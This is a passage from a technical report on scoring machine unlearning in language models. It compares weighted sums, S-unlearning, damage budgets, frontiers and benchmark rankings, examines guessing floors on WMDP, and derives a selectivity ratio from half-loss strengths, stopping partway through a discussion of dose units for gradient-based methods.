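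Percentage changes are also not adjusted for guessing. On four-option questions, a model that starts at 41.5% can lose only 40% of its score before it reaches the 25% expected from guessing. Perfect removal without any damage would therefore give a utility of 19.9 in cybersecurity, but 31.5 in biosecurity, where the same model started at 67.5%. Scoring below 25% raises the utility further, and this model's highest cybersecurity utility, 22.1, came with an accuracy of 23.0%.

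Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, correct for guessing and multiply instead of adding. Their score, S-unlearning, uses the accuracy $U$ on hazardous questions and the accuracy $R$ on MMLU:

$$\bar U = 1 - \frac{U - 0.25}{0.75}, \qquad \bar R = \frac{R - 0.25}{0.75}, \qquad \text{S-unlearning} = \bar U \cdot \bar R ,$$

with both factors limited to the range from 0 to 1. The product is useful for exposing collapse. Two of the twelve models they altered to remove hazardous knowledge scored 0.00, which means that MMLU accuracy had fallen to about the level of guessing.

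S-unlearning has a different flaw, which is that models score above zero before any unlearning. The four untouched models scored between 0.27 and 0.30 because the score gives a model credit for hazardous answers it never knew. This can reverse the ranking of two methods, as in an invented example with methods C and D. Both start from the same model and are tested on four-option exams.

| | Original | Method C | Method D |
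|---|---|---|---|
| Target exam | 65% | 45% | 28% |
| General exam | 60% | 59% | 48% |
| Weighted sum | 0 | 14.6 | 18.5 |
| S-unlearning | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.29 |

The weighted sum favors D and S-unlearning favors C, but multiplying the two terms doesn't by itself cause this reversal. Suppose removal is measured from the original model's score, so that a drop from 65% to 25% counts as complete removal. C then removes 50% of the target and keeps 97% of the general ability above guessing, while D removes 92.5% and keeps 66%. The products are 0.49 for C and 0.61 for D, which puts D ahead again.

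### The most removal within a damage budget

Another approach is to decide in advance how much damage is acceptable and then report the most removal a method achieves within that limit. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, did this for activation steering. They varied the strength $s$ and reported the lowest rate of unwanted output $B(s)$ among the settings that met two conditions:

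$$\min_s B(s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{PPL}(s) \le 1.05\,\text{PPL}(0), \quad M(s) \ge 0.97\,M(0) .$$

Perplexity (PPL) measures how poorly the model predicts ordinary text, here sentences from Wikipedia. $M$ is the average probability the model assigns to the correct answers on MMLU.

Without steering, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters produced toxic text 6.52% of the time. DSAS, an existing method that steers more strongly when it detects the unwanted behavior, lowered this to 3.52% within the budget. Adding GAPS, which limits the steering to neurons that currently seem to express the behavior, lowered it to 0.48%.

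This is easier to interpret than a weighted sum, because the acceptable damage is explicit. But the two methods did not come equally close to the limits. At its reported setting, DSAS had slightly lower perplexity than the original model and 2.2% lower MMLU. GAPS had 3.0% higher perplexity and 2.9% lower MMLU. A strength between those tested might have brought DSAS closer to the limits and reduced toxicity further. The curves over the whole range of strengths also favor GAPS, so the ranking probably holds, but the size of the gap is less certain.

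The result also depends on the budget. If the limit on the relative drop in the general exam is 3%, the invented method C qualifies and D does not, but if the limit is 20%, both qualify and D wins. A budget also limits damage only to the abilities it measures. Fereidouni and colleagues also removed concepts such as "baby", but general text and a general exam would reveal little about whether the model could still write about children.

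### Frontiers over many settings

Researchers can avoid choosing a budget by plotting a frontier. They run a method at many settings, plot removal against remaining ability, and keep the settings that no other setting beats on both. *Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) compares seven methods this way because the rule for selecting a single setting can change which method looks best.

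They summarized each frontier by the area under it. Let $f_j$ be the removal at setting $j$, scaled so that 0 is the original model and 1 is the goal, such as random guessing or the behavior of a retrained model. Let $u_j$ be the share of the original model's general ability that remains. Then

$$F(x) = \max\{u_j : f_j \ge x\}, \qquad A = \int_0^1 F(x)\,dx ,$$

where $F(x)$ is the most ability the method can keep while removing at least $x$. A perfect method has an area of 1. On average, the new method that Shkabrii and colleagues proposed, PINT, had an area of 0.95, and the best of the six older methods had 0.90.

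With only one setting, the area is removal multiplied by remaining ability, so C has 0.49 and D has 0.61, as before. If adding a stronger setting of C removes 92.5% of the target and keeps 80% of the general ability, C's area rises to 0.83. D might also improve with more settings, so the comparison is fair only if both methods are tried over a similar range of settings.

*Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) likewise varied the setting that controls the tradeoff and summarized the resulting curve by its area. But a single number can still hide important differences between methods. Suppose one method does no damage until it has removed 80% of the target and then destroys the model, while another can remove the whole target and keep 80% of the model's ability. Both have an area of 0.80, but only the second would help a developer who needs complete removal.

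The frontier also depends on how researchers measure removal. On the news task of MUSE, with every method, the model lost at least a third of its general ability before it answered questions about the removed articles as poorly as the retrained model did. When Shkabrii and colleagues measured whether the same models could reproduce the articles word for word, the model treated with PINT matched the retrained model while keeping 91% of its general ability.

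A frontier also leaves out the intervention strength. Adjacent points may come from different learning rates or loss weights, so a reader cannot see how quickly damage grows as one setting increases. The reader also cannot find the strengths at which the target capability and a neighboring one each fall by half, which a selectivity ratio would compare.

### How much rankings depend on the setting

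The clearest evidence against relying on one setting comes from models that process images as well as text. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed knowledge of real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits from such models. They scored each method by the model's average performance on concepts it should keep minus its average on concepts it should forget, using questions and images that were not in the training data.

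KL Min combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on the retain set. On LLaVA-1.5-7B with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, RMU clearly outperformed KL Min, which seemed to do nothing. At $5 \times 10^{-5}$, KL Min won by a wide margin. Each comparison gave both methods the same settings, which can be unfair because a learning rate that is strong for one method can be weak for another. A third method, which trains the model to say that it doesn't know, had almost no effect on another model at three of the four learning rates tested, but worked at the fourth.

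Chew and colleagues therefore tuned each method separately, which is an improvement but doesn't settle the ranking. KL Min came third of nine on LLaVA and seventh on Qwen3-VL-8B, while RMU came fifth and fourth. On LLaVA, five of the eight methods with a learning rate did best at the highest value in their search, so a higher one might have worked better.

Their ranking also uses one number, which hides some large losses. Gradient difference came first on LLaVA, even though the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about images of retained concepts fell from 72% to 48%. Gains on other questions about those concepts, such as filling in blanks, offset the loss. RMU's average on Qwen3-VL-8B combined two very different results. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the removed concepts fell from 89% to 2% when the questions used images, but only from 86% to 84% when they named the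 concept in words, so the model still had the knowledge but could no longer connect it to the images.

*Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) found the same instability in such models. It describes the learning rate as a dose and ranks methods by how close they come to a retrained model. Methods that ranked higher at $10^{-5}$ tended to rank lower at $10^{-4}$, with rank correlations of −0.60 and −0.55. One method had the lowest accuracy on the forget set at every learning rate, but at $10^{-4}$ it was the farthest from the retrained model because it had removed too much.

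A method's ranking can also depend on the training objective. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) compared ten methods that choose which of a model's weights to train during unlearning. When the objective changed from NPO to SimNPO, a variant that does not refer back to the original model, Projected Causal fell from first to eighth and FILA rose from eighth to second.

### What OpenUnlearning standardized

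OpenUnlearning puts nine unlearning methods, sixteen metrics and three benchmarks (TOFU, MUSE and WMDP) into one software library. Researchers can now use a metric from one benchmark on another, which previously required new code. Dorna and colleagues also released more than 450 models and used them to test twelve of the metrics.

The first test was for faithfulness, or how well a metric distinguishes models that have the target knowledge from models that don't. It used 30 small models trained on facts about TOFU's invented authors, including the ones to be forgotten, and 30 others trained without those facts. The form of the training text was varied to make the test harder, for instance by turning questions and answers into biographies. Faithfulness is the probability that the metric is higher for a randomly chosen model with the knowledge than for one without it, so a value of 0.5 is no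 better than chance.

The second test was for robustness. Dorna and colleagues took unlearned models that a metric had passed and altered them in two ways. One was to store the weights at lower precision, which adds no knowledge, so a metric lost points if its reading went up. The other was to train the models briefly on the forgotten facts. A model that had truly lost the facts should learn them no faster than one that never had them, so the score was

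$$R = \min\left(\frac{\text{rise in the metric for the retrained model}}{\text{rise in the metric for the unlearned model}},\ 1\right).$$

They took the harmonic mean of the two robustness scores, then the harmonic mean of that result and faithfulness. Extraction strength, which measures how little of an answer's beginning the model needs to complete the rest, scored highest overall, at 0.85. The truth ratio, on which TOFU's forget quality is based, had the highest faithfulness, 0.95, but scored only 0.43 on relearning. Metrics designed to detect whether a text was in the training data were nearly as faithful, but most did poorly after the change in precision.

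This is useful evidence about measuring removal, but all of it comes from one small model and one set of invented facts. It does not cover collateral damage, because nobody in this experiment damaged a neighboring capability by a known amount and checked which metrics detected the damage.

Dorna and colleagues then ranked eight unlearning methods on TOFU, with 27 tuning runs for each. They scored forgetting, utility and privacy between 0 and 1. The forgetting score combines four of the metrics they had tested, and the utility score combines performance on other questions with fluency. The privacy score measures how closely the model resembles a retrained one in tests for traces of the forgotten text. The table shows four of the methods, with the harmonic mean of all three scores and the harmonic mean of forgetting and utility alone.

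| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | All three | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 (1st) | 0.49 (6th) |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 (2nd) | 0.53 (5th) |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 (4th) |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 (8th) | 0.87 (1st) |

Gradient difference moves from last place to first when the score omits privacy. It makes the forgotten answers so improbable that the model no longer resembles one that was never trained on them. The retrained model, which is supposed to be the ideal, scores 0.99 on utility but only 0.31 on forgetting. The harmonic mean of the two is 0.47, which would rank it below six of the eight methods.

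The tuning makes the ranking even harder to interpret. Dorna and colleagues chose each method's setting by forgetting and utility. They left privacy out of the tuning because a developer would not normally have a retrained model to compare with, but they included it in the main ranking. Tuning this way favors settings that forget a great deal, which then score poorly on privacy. Gradient difference might have ranked much higher with a gentler setting. Dorna and colleagues acknowledge that the selection rule can significantly affect the rankings and leave the choice of an ideal rule to future work.

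### The case for a single number

Despite these problems, a single number is useful. A competition needs a way to pick a winner, and Dorna and colleagues took their ranking procedure from the unlearning challenge at SemEval 2025. Automatic tuning needs a single quantity to maximize. Zhu and colleagues used their weighted sum to choose the three best settings for each experiment before running the full MMLU exam. A developer choosing between methods may also not want to study a page of curves.

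A detailed breakdown does not always change the ranking. *Beyond Single-Value Metrics* (Lang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) divided cyberattack knowledge into concepts such as reconnaissance and evading defenses, then estimated how well models knew each one during unlearning. The average over concepts correlated with plain accuracy at 0.93, so accuracy was a good guide to overall removal. But gradient ascent and NPO could lower accuracy by similar amounts while leaving different concepts intact. That difference could matter more than the average to a developer worried about one kind of attack.

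The most serious objection to reporting many settings is the computing time and money it takes. Shkabrii and colleagues ran about 2,400 settings, which took roughly 2,000 hours on H100 GPUs, the processors used to train large models. In *Learning What to Forget* (2026), one final evaluation cost about $180 in fees for a language model that judged the answers, so the researchers tuned their methods with a cheaper score.

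But most of the 2,400 settings came from a thorough search of seven methods on eight tasks, and a single curve needs far fewer. On the WMDP cybersecurity task, PINT took about 24 minutes of training and 11 minutes of evaluation per setting on two GPUs, so ten settings would take just under six hours. Steering takes even less compute, because changing the strength requires no new training. Many teams also already have the necessary models, since tuning a method means running it at several settings, though they usually publish only the best one.

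If a team reports its results at every setting it tested, both the team and readers who prefer a different score can calculate a weighted sum, an area or the best result within a budget. Readers cannot recover those results from the final number alone. If a full evaluation takes too many resources to repeat at every setting, a team could plot the curve with a less demanding score and check it with the full evaluation at two or three points.

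## How would a selectivity ratio be computed for a model?

A team that has tested a method at several strengths has most of what it needs to compute a selectivity ratio. It still has to put the losses on a common scale and find the strength at which half of each capability is lost.

### A common scale for losses

A 15-point drop on one exam can be as serious as a 30-point drop on another, because models start at different scores and few exams bottom out at zero. The remedy is to divide each drop by the largest drop possible. Let $a(s)$ be the score at intervention strength $s$, so that $a(0)$ is the original score, and let the floor $a_{\text{floor}}$ be the score of a model that lacks the capability. The fraction lost is

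$$f(s) = \frac{a(0) - a(s)}{a(0) - a_{\text{floor}}} .$$

It is 0 for an unchanged capability and 1 for one that has gone.

When Li and colleagues applied RMU to Zephyr-7B, the model lost 32.5 points in biosecurity and 15.8 in cybersecurity. The biosecurity score started much higher, so the losses are better compared as fractions of each starting score's distance above a 25% floor. Those fractions are 0.84 for biosecurity, 0.83 for cybersecurity, and 0.03 for the one-point drop on MMLU.

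*Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) already measures forgetting this way. On the cybersecurity questions, a drop from 44.0% to 28.9% counts as 0.795 of the possible loss. Dividing by what the original model could lose avoids the flaw in the score Atil and colleagues use, which credits untouched models with forgetting answers they could never give.

Each neighboring capability needs its own floor, the score expected from guessing, and the model must start well above it. A model that scores 31% on 100 four-option questions can lose only six points before it reaches the 25% floor, and the standard error of its score is almost five points. Such a test won't produce a useful dose-response curve.

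### What would a model score without the capability?

A model can score above 25%, the obvious floor for WMDP, without knowing anything hazardous. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) found that the longest option is correct in 42% of the biosecurity questions. A small Gemma model answered 172 of the questions correctly in every ordering of the options, and did so for 39 of them without seeing the question. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) separates questions with such shortcuts from the rest. Its baseline model scored 73% on the shortcut questions and 43% on the more robust ones, so the robust ones are a better test of the target and have a more believable floor of 25%.

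Some questions also test knowledge that nobody wants to remove. Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, read a sample of 128 WMDP cybersecurity questions and judged 20 of them harmless, such as one about the command that changes a file's permissions. Their model originally scored 58%. If it kept that accuracy on the harmless questions and guessed on the others, it would score

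$$\frac{0.25 \times 108 + 0.58 \times 20}{128} \approx 0.30 .$$

A model with none of the target capability would score 37% if it answered every harmless question correctly, and the unlearned model also scored 37%. Whether the unlearned model has lost most or all of the target capability depends on which score is used as the floor, the score that represents no target capability.

| Assumption about the 20 harmless questions | Floor | Fraction lost when the score falls from 58% to 37% |
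|---|---|---|
| The model guesses on them too | 25% | 0.64 |
| It keeps its usual accuracy of 58% | 30% | 0.75 |
| It answers all of them correctly | 37% | 1.00 |

With only 128 questions, the true share of harmless ones could plausibly be from 10% to 23%, and other readers might classify some questions differently.

The floor also depends on the exact target. *SHRED* (Hu, Rostami and colleagues, 2026) searched WMDP's forget sets for keywords from the correct answers. It found at least one keyword for 93% of the biosecurity questions but only 46% of the cybersecurity questions, and many of those matches were accidental. In one, the answer mentioned a "special character" in a password, while the matching text used "specially" in a passage about computer memory. Of five matches the researchers inspected, one reflected shared knowledge. They estimate that the forget set contains the answers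 to 10–15% of the cybersecurity questions, but five matches are very weak evidence for any such figure.

Researchers have to define the target before they can calculate what fraction of it was removed, because the definition determines the floor (the score expected if the target were completely removed). If the target is only what the model learned from those documents, the floor is close to the original score, because a model that never read them would answer most of the questions equally well. If the target is hazardous cybersecurity knowledge from any source, the floor is much lower.

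Where retraining is practical, researchers can measure the floor directly by training a model without the target data. For the Harry Potter task in MUSE, Hu and colleagues report the average probability that a model gives to correct answers about the removed text. It was 0.594 for the original model, 0.289 for a model trained without the books, and 0.030 for the original after gradient ascent. The fraction lost is (0.594 − 0.030) / (0.594 − 0.289) = 1.85. Values above 1 are worth reporting as they are, because they show that the method made the model worse on the removed text than a model never trained on it.

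Chance accuracy may be the wrong floor even when the tested facts are invented. Easley and Farquhar found that Gemma 2 9B scored above 63% on multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors without any training on them. In their example question, five of the six options contain wording that marks them as mistaken or inaccurate. They removed all the questions that the model could answer this way.

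### Half-loss strength and the ratio

The half-loss strength, $s_{50}$, is the strength at which the fraction lost reaches 0.5. The selectivity ratio compares a neighbor with the target:

$$R = \frac{s_{50}(\text{neighbor})}{s_{50}(\text{target})} .$$

If a model loses half of the target capability after 100 training steps and half of a neighboring capability after 1,000, the selectivity ratio is 10. A ratio above 1 means the model loses half of the target capability first.

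An error in the floor makes the selectivity ratio wrong too. In the cybersecurity example, a researcher who assumes a floor of 25% would take the target's half-loss strength to be the strength at which accuracy falls to 41.5%. If the true floor is 37%, the model has lost 79% of the target capability at that strength. With a Hill curve of slope 1, the estimated half-loss strength is then 3.7 times too high, and the selectivity ratio is too low by the same factor. With a slope of 3, the factor is 1.5.

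### Has anyone reported this ratio?

No unlearning or editing paper appears to report a ratio of half-loss strengths for a target and its neighbor, but a few report some of the measurements it needs. Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, edited the final layer of an image classifier to suppress one class at a time, such as churches, and recorded the strength at which accuracy on that class fell to 50%. This is close to a half-loss strength for a class that the model originally recognized nearly every time, because a strong edit reduces accuracy to almost zero. Flovik used it to compare how much each class relies on its main feature. When the target was churches, accuracy on the other classes stayed high over the range tested, so their half-loss strengths may lie beyond that range.

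Jing, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Memory Localization*, recorded separate onsets for the target, related questions and general ability as they steered a small language model. An onset is the first tested strength at which an effect exceeds nearly all those produced by random steering vectors. For one chemistry question, the onset was −0.25 for the target and 0.5 for the related questions. Dividing the magnitudes gives a ratio of 2, but the signs differ because the damage to the related questions appeared when they steered in the opposite direction. They also tested only three magnitudes, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5, so a ratio of onsets could take only a handful of values. They describe the onsets as properties of the tested strengths and do not use them to estimate a continuous curve.

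The nearest published ratio compares two settings for the same behavior. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) measured how much steering a model needs in ordinary chat and as an agent with tools. Gemma 3 12B reached its half-effect at a strength of 2,320 in chat and 1,434 as an agent. For one behavior in Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 33.0 and 20.6. The differences, 886 and 12, are hard to compare because the two models need steering vectors of very different sizes, but the agent-to-chat ratios are almost the same, at 0.62 and 0.63.

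A selectivity ratio compares the strengths needed for the same effect, but other papers use similar names for measures that compare the sizes of effects at one setting. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) uses target selectivity, which compares the change in a chosen feature of an image model with the average change in other features. *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions* (2026) defines selectivity as the amount removed minus the damage to what should remain. The Intervention Specificity Index in *RACE* (2026) combines the relative accuracy drops on target and general benchmarks after researchers switch off selected neurons.

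### From the ratio to collateral damage

A developer probably wants to remove far more than half of the target capability, and a ratio of half-loss strengths doesn't directly give the damage at that level of removal. The following derivation and the later ones for units and unequal slopes are worked out from the Hill equation and don't come from the unlearning literature.

Suppose both capabilities follow Hill curves that run from 0 to 1 with the same slope $h$. For the target, write $s_T$ for the half-loss strength and $f_T$ for the fraction lost:

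$$f_T = \frac{s^h}{s_T^h + s^h}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{f_T}{1-f_T} = \left(\frac{s}{s_T}\right)^{h} .$$

The left side of the second equation is the odds, the fraction lost divided by the fraction kept. A capability that is 90% gone has odds of 9. The neighbor's odds are $(s/s_N)^h$, and dividing one by the other makes the strength cancel out:

$$\frac{\text{odds}(f_T)}{\text{odds}(f_N)} = \left(\frac{s_N}{s_T}\right)^{h} = R^{\,h} .$$

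The neighbor's loss at any level of removal therefore depends on both the ratio and the slope. These are the results for a ratio of 10.

| Target lost | Neighbor lost, slope 1 | Neighbor lost, slope 2 | Neighbor lost, slope 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9.1% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 47% | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| 99% | 91% | 50% | 9.0% |

With a slope of 1, removing 90% of the target takes a strength of $9s_T$, which is nearly the neighbor's half-loss strength. With a slope of 3, it takes only about $2.1s_T$. To keep the neighbor's loss to 5% at that level of removal, a method needs $R^h = 171$, which means a selectivity ratio of 171 with a slope of 1, 13 with a slope of 2, or 5.6 with a slope of 3.

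A ratio of effects is a poor substitute because it changes with the dose. In the table, with a slope of 1, the target has lost 5.5 times as much as the neighbor when the target is half gone, but only 1.1 times as much when the target is 99% gone. Pinto found the same problem in real data. In Llama 3.1 8B, the steering effect in the agent setting divided by the effect in chat ranged from 0.07 to 1.11, depending on the steering strength. In all five cases tested, the ratio was above 1 at some strengths and below 1 at others.

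If the slopes are assumed equal, $R^h$ can be estimated from a single setting. The invented method A took 30 points off the target and 3 off the neighbor, and B took off 20 and 1. If both exams had 40 points to lose, A removed 75% of the target and 7.5% of the neighbor, so its $R^h$ is 37. B removed 50% and 2.5%, so its $R^h$ is 39. If A were turned down until it took 20 points off the target, it would take about 1.05 points off the neighbor, almost the same as B. But the two published results aren't enough to test whether the slopes are equal.

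### What changes with the unit of dose

Pharmacologists can measure every drug as a concentration. Steps of gradient ascent, by contrast, have several possible units, and the choice affects the ratio.

Multiplying the dose by a constant is harmless. If each step processes 32 examples and the researcher counts examples, both half-loss strengths become 32 times as large and $R$ stays the same. Raising the dose to a power is different. Replace $s$ with $s^p$, and the half-loss strengths become $s_T^p$ and $s_N^p$, so the ratio becomes $R^p$. The slope changes from $h$ to $h/p$ because the curve is now stretched or compressed on the logarithmic axis. These changes cancel:

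$$(R^{\,p})^{\,h/p} = R^{\,h} .$$

Suppose the distance the weights move grows with the square root of the number of steps. One researcher plots the results against the number of steps, another against distance, and a third against the square of the number of steps, which is a less sensible choice.

| Dose | Selectivity ratio | Slope | $R^h$ | Neighbor lost at 90% removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 10 | 1 | 10 | 47% |
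| Distance moved | 3.2 | 2 | 10 | 47% |
| Steps squared | 100 | 0.5 | 10 | 47% |

All three describe the same models. Nothing about the method has improved when the ratio goes from 3.2 to 100.

Some reasonable changes of unit don't amount to raising the dose to a power. If pruning 10% of the neurons halves the target and pruning 50% halves the neighbor, the ratio is 5. A researcher who instead counts rounds of pruning, each of which removes 2% of the remaining neurons, needs about 5.2 rounds for the target and 34.3 for the neighbor, a ratio of 6.6. A curve that fitted the Hill equation may no longer fit it after such a change. The tradeoff curve, which plots the neighbor's loss against the target's, stays the same because each point on it comes from a model, and relabeling the dose does not change the model.

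The ratio is therefore most useful within one method and one unit. A researcher can use it to compare neighbors in a single series of runs, where their order is the same in any unit that increases with the intervention. They can also use it to compare two targets or two models if the unit means the same thing for both and the slopes are similar.

Comparing ratios between methods is riskier because their slopes can differ. Suppose method E has a ratio of 10 and a slope of 1, while method F has a ratio of 4 and a slope of 3. Then $R^h$ is 10 for E and 64 for F. At 90% removal of the target capability, E removes 47% of the neighboring capability and F removes 12%, even though E has the higher selectivity ratio.

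### Collateral at matched removal

A safer way to compare methods is to choose a level of removal for the target capability and report how much of the neighboring capability the model loses under each method at that level. This measure, collateral at matched removal, doesn't require a unit of dose, a Hill curve or a half-loss strength for the neighbor. It still requires a floor, and readers need to know which level of removal the researchers chose.

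*SAUL* (2026) made such a comparison by tuning four unlearning methods until their average accuracy on the biosecurity and cybersecurity questions was near 25%, less than half a point apart, and then comparing their MMLU scores. Three methods scored between 53.5% and 54.2%, and the fourth, Relearning-resilient, scored 41.4%. The original model scored 58.1%, so with a floor of 25%, the first three had lost 12% to 14% of their general ability and the fourth had lost half.

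When methods are matched at the floor, however, one may have overshot more than another, because once the target's score reaches 25%, a stronger setting can keep damaging other capabilities without lowering that score further. Small errors in the removal level also matter more near the floor. With a ratio of 10 and a slope of 1, the neighbor's loss rises from 76% to 91% as removal goes from 97% to 99%, but only from 9.1% to 9.8% as removal goes from 50% to 52%. Comparing methods at 80% or 90% removal avoids much of both problems, because the target's score can still move in both directions.

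Getting a match doesn't have to take much extra training. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) saved the model after every pass through the data and compared saved versions with nearly identical accuracy on the target. If no version has exactly the chosen level of removal, a researcher can interpolate. Suppose one setting removes 80% of the target and 5% of the neighbor, and the next removes 95% and 20%. Linear interpolation gives a neighbor loss of 15% at 90% removal. Interpolating the log odds, which fall on a straight line when both capabilities follow Hill curves, gives 11%. If a decision depends on that difference, another setting in between is worth running.

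Researchers can also match methods on damage and compare them on another measure. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) varied the strength of its methods and compared versions whose performance on the retain set fell in the same band. RMU had no version in some bands. Matching on removal can leave similar gaps, because a method that never removes more than 60% of the target can't be compared with another at 90%.

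### Unequal slopes

The neighbor's curve may be steeper or shallower than the target's. With slopes $h_T$ and $h_N$, the relation becomes

$$\text{odds}(f_N) = \frac{\text{odds}(f_T)^{\,h_N/h_T}}{R^{\,h_N}} ,$$

and one selectivity ratio can describe very different kinds of damage. Both rows below have a ratio of 10.

| Slopes | Neighbor lost at 50% removal | At 90% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target 3, neighbor 1 | 9.1% | 17% | 32% |
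| Target 1, neighbor 3 | 0.1% | 42% | 99.9% |

When the neighbor curve is steep, the intervention appears to do almost no damage to the neighbor at 50% removal. Beyond about 97% removal, the neighbor has lost more than the target, even though the selectivity ratio is well above 1. A developer who stopped at 50% removal and extrapolated would greatly underestimate the damage to the neighbor at higher levels of removal.

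Pinto's measurements give some reason to expect unequal slopes. In Llama 3.1 8B, the agent setting needed 1.25 more units of strength than chat to reach 10% of the effect, and 0.78 more to reach 90%. If the two settings followed Hill curves with the same slope and limits, the gap would widen as the effect grew. This is only a hint about targets and neighbors, because the uncertainty ranges for the two gaps overlap and the measurements compare two settings for one behavior. Reporting collateral at two or three levels of removal would reveal the problem without curve fitting.

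### When a half-loss strength is missing

If the experiment stops before a neighbor loses half its performance, it gives only a lower bound on the ratio. For example, if the target's half-loss strength is 100 and the neighbor still has more than half its performance at 800, the highest strength tested, then $R$ is greater than 8.

Alternatively, the neighbor's loss may level off below half. Suppose it levels off at 30% and reaches 15% at a strength of 5, while the target is half gone at a strength of 10. The neighbor has no half-loss strength, so a table might show the selectivity ratio as infinite. But if both curves have a slope of 1, the neighbor has lost 28% by the time 90% of the target is gone. A researcher who used the midpoint of the neighbor's own curve, as an EC50 does, would get a ratio of 0.5 and conclude that the neighbor is more sensitive than the target. Neither ratio describes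 the damage well, whereas collateral at matched removal gives the 28% directly.

If the method never removes half of the target capability, it isn't effective enough to have a selectivity ratio. The most useful figure to report is then the largest fraction of the capability it removed.

Widely spaced strengths make the ratio uncertain even when both half-loss strengths exist. Suppose a researcher doubles the strength each time and finds the target's half-loss strength between 100 and 200 and the neighbor's between 800 and 1,600. The ratio could be anything from 4 to 16. Pinto fitted a curve only if there were at least five strengths, the highest was at least four times the lowest, and the midpoint lay within that range. Only one of 25 sets of measurements from an earlier study met these conditions.

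A fitted curve can also put the midpoint in the wrong place. In one of Pinto's cases, the steering effect in the agent setting was almost complete at a strength of 30 and had vanished by 43, where the model's output was no longer coherent. The fitted curve placed the midpoint at 37, where the effect was already falling. Based on that midpoint, the agent setting appeared to need 20 units more than chat, but based on where the measured effect first crossed half, it appeared to need about 4 fewer. Pinto excluded the case. The same could happen with a target whose score drops and then partly recovers at higher strengths, so a half-loss strength should be reported with the measurements around it.

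### Scoring a panel of six capabilities

A real intervention affects many neighbors, and the panel measures from pharmacology can combine those effects. The invented panel below has one target, four neighbors and a distant control. Intervention strength is measured in training steps, and all six curves have a slope of 2.

| Capability | Half-loss strength | Selectivity ratio | Share of total | Lost at 90% removal |
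|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous virology (target) | 100 | – | 56.2% | 90% |
| General virology | 200 | 2 | 28.1% | 69% |
| Microbiology | 500 | 5 | 11.2% | 26% |
| Medicine | 2,000 | 20 | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Chemistry | 5,000 | 50 | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| World history (distant control) | 10,000 | 100 | 0.6% | 0.1% |

The shares in the table come from Uitdehaag and Zaman's selectivity entropy, with 1 divided by each half-loss strength in place of the association constant. The entropy is 1.11, about what three equally affected capabilities would give.

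The entropy is hard to defend for a model. Drug molecules are divided among proteins, but a training run has no fixed supply of anything to divide among capabilities. The entropy also depends on how dose is measured. Using the square root of the number of steps raises it from 1.11 to 1.52, or about 4.6 equally affected capabilities, even though the models are identical. Nor does it reflect which capability is the target, since it would still be 1.11 if general virology had the lowest half-loss strength and the target came second.

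The selectivity score is easier to adapt. It counts the capabilities other than the target that lose more than 10% when 90% of the target is gone. General virology and microbiology do, so the score is 2 out of 5, or 0.4, whatever unit the dose is measured in. The 10% threshold is still arbitrary, and the score would be 0.2 with a threshold of 30% and 0.6 with one of 2%. General virology has lost more than two-thirds and microbiology about a quarter, but both count equally, so the score is best published with the individual losses.

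## What is the dose in a gradient-based method?

The dose in the invented panel was the number of training steps, but a team that removes a capability by gradient training could use other units. It could use another setting it chooses, such as the learning rate or the weights on the forget and retain losses. It could also use a measured effect of the training, such as how far the model's parameters moved or how much its predictions changed. The selectivity ratio depends on the unit, so readers need to know what each unit holds fixed, whether a higher dose always removes more of the target, and whether equal doses mean the same thing for different methods and models.

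| Candidate dose | What stays fixed | Does more always remove more? | Comparable across methods and models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | Steps, data, loss weights | For some methods | No |
| Number of steps | Learning rate, data, loss weights | Not with a retain loss | No |
| Weight on the forget or retain loss | Learning rate, steps, data | Usually, sometimes with a sudden jump | No |
| Multiplier on the finished weight change | Direction of the change | Usually, up to a plateau | No |
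| Distance moved by the weights | Size of the change, in any direction | No | Poorly |
| KL divergence on neutral text | Average change in predictions on that text | No | Yes, on the same text |
| Compute | Time or money spent | No | Yes, but it does not describe the model |

No candidate does well in both of the last two columns. The reasons start with what a single training step does.

### One small step

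Take one step of gradient ascent on the target, with no retain loss. Write $g_T$ for the gradient of the target's loss and $g_N$ for the gradient of a neighbor's loss. Each gradient lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. A step of size $\varepsilon$ changes the weights by $\varepsilon g_T$. When the step is small, any loss changes by the dot product of its own gradient and the change in the weights:

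$$\Delta L_T \approx \varepsilon\,\lVert g_T\rVert^2, \qquad \Delta L_N \approx \varepsilon\,(g_T \cdot g_N), \qquad \frac{\Delta L_N}{\Delta L_T} \approx \frac{g_T \cdot g_N}{\lVert g_T\rVert^2} .$$

The step size cancels out of the last expression. Suppose $\lVert g_T\rVert^2 = 4$ and $g_T \cdot g_N = 0.8$. A step of 0.001 raises the target's loss by 0.004 and the neighbor's by 0.0008. Doubling the step doubles both increases, so the neighbor's loss still rises one-fifth as much as the target's. If the gradients never changed, and each capability were half gone after the same rise in loss, the selectivity ratio would be 5 whether the dose was the learning rate, the number of steps or the distance moved.

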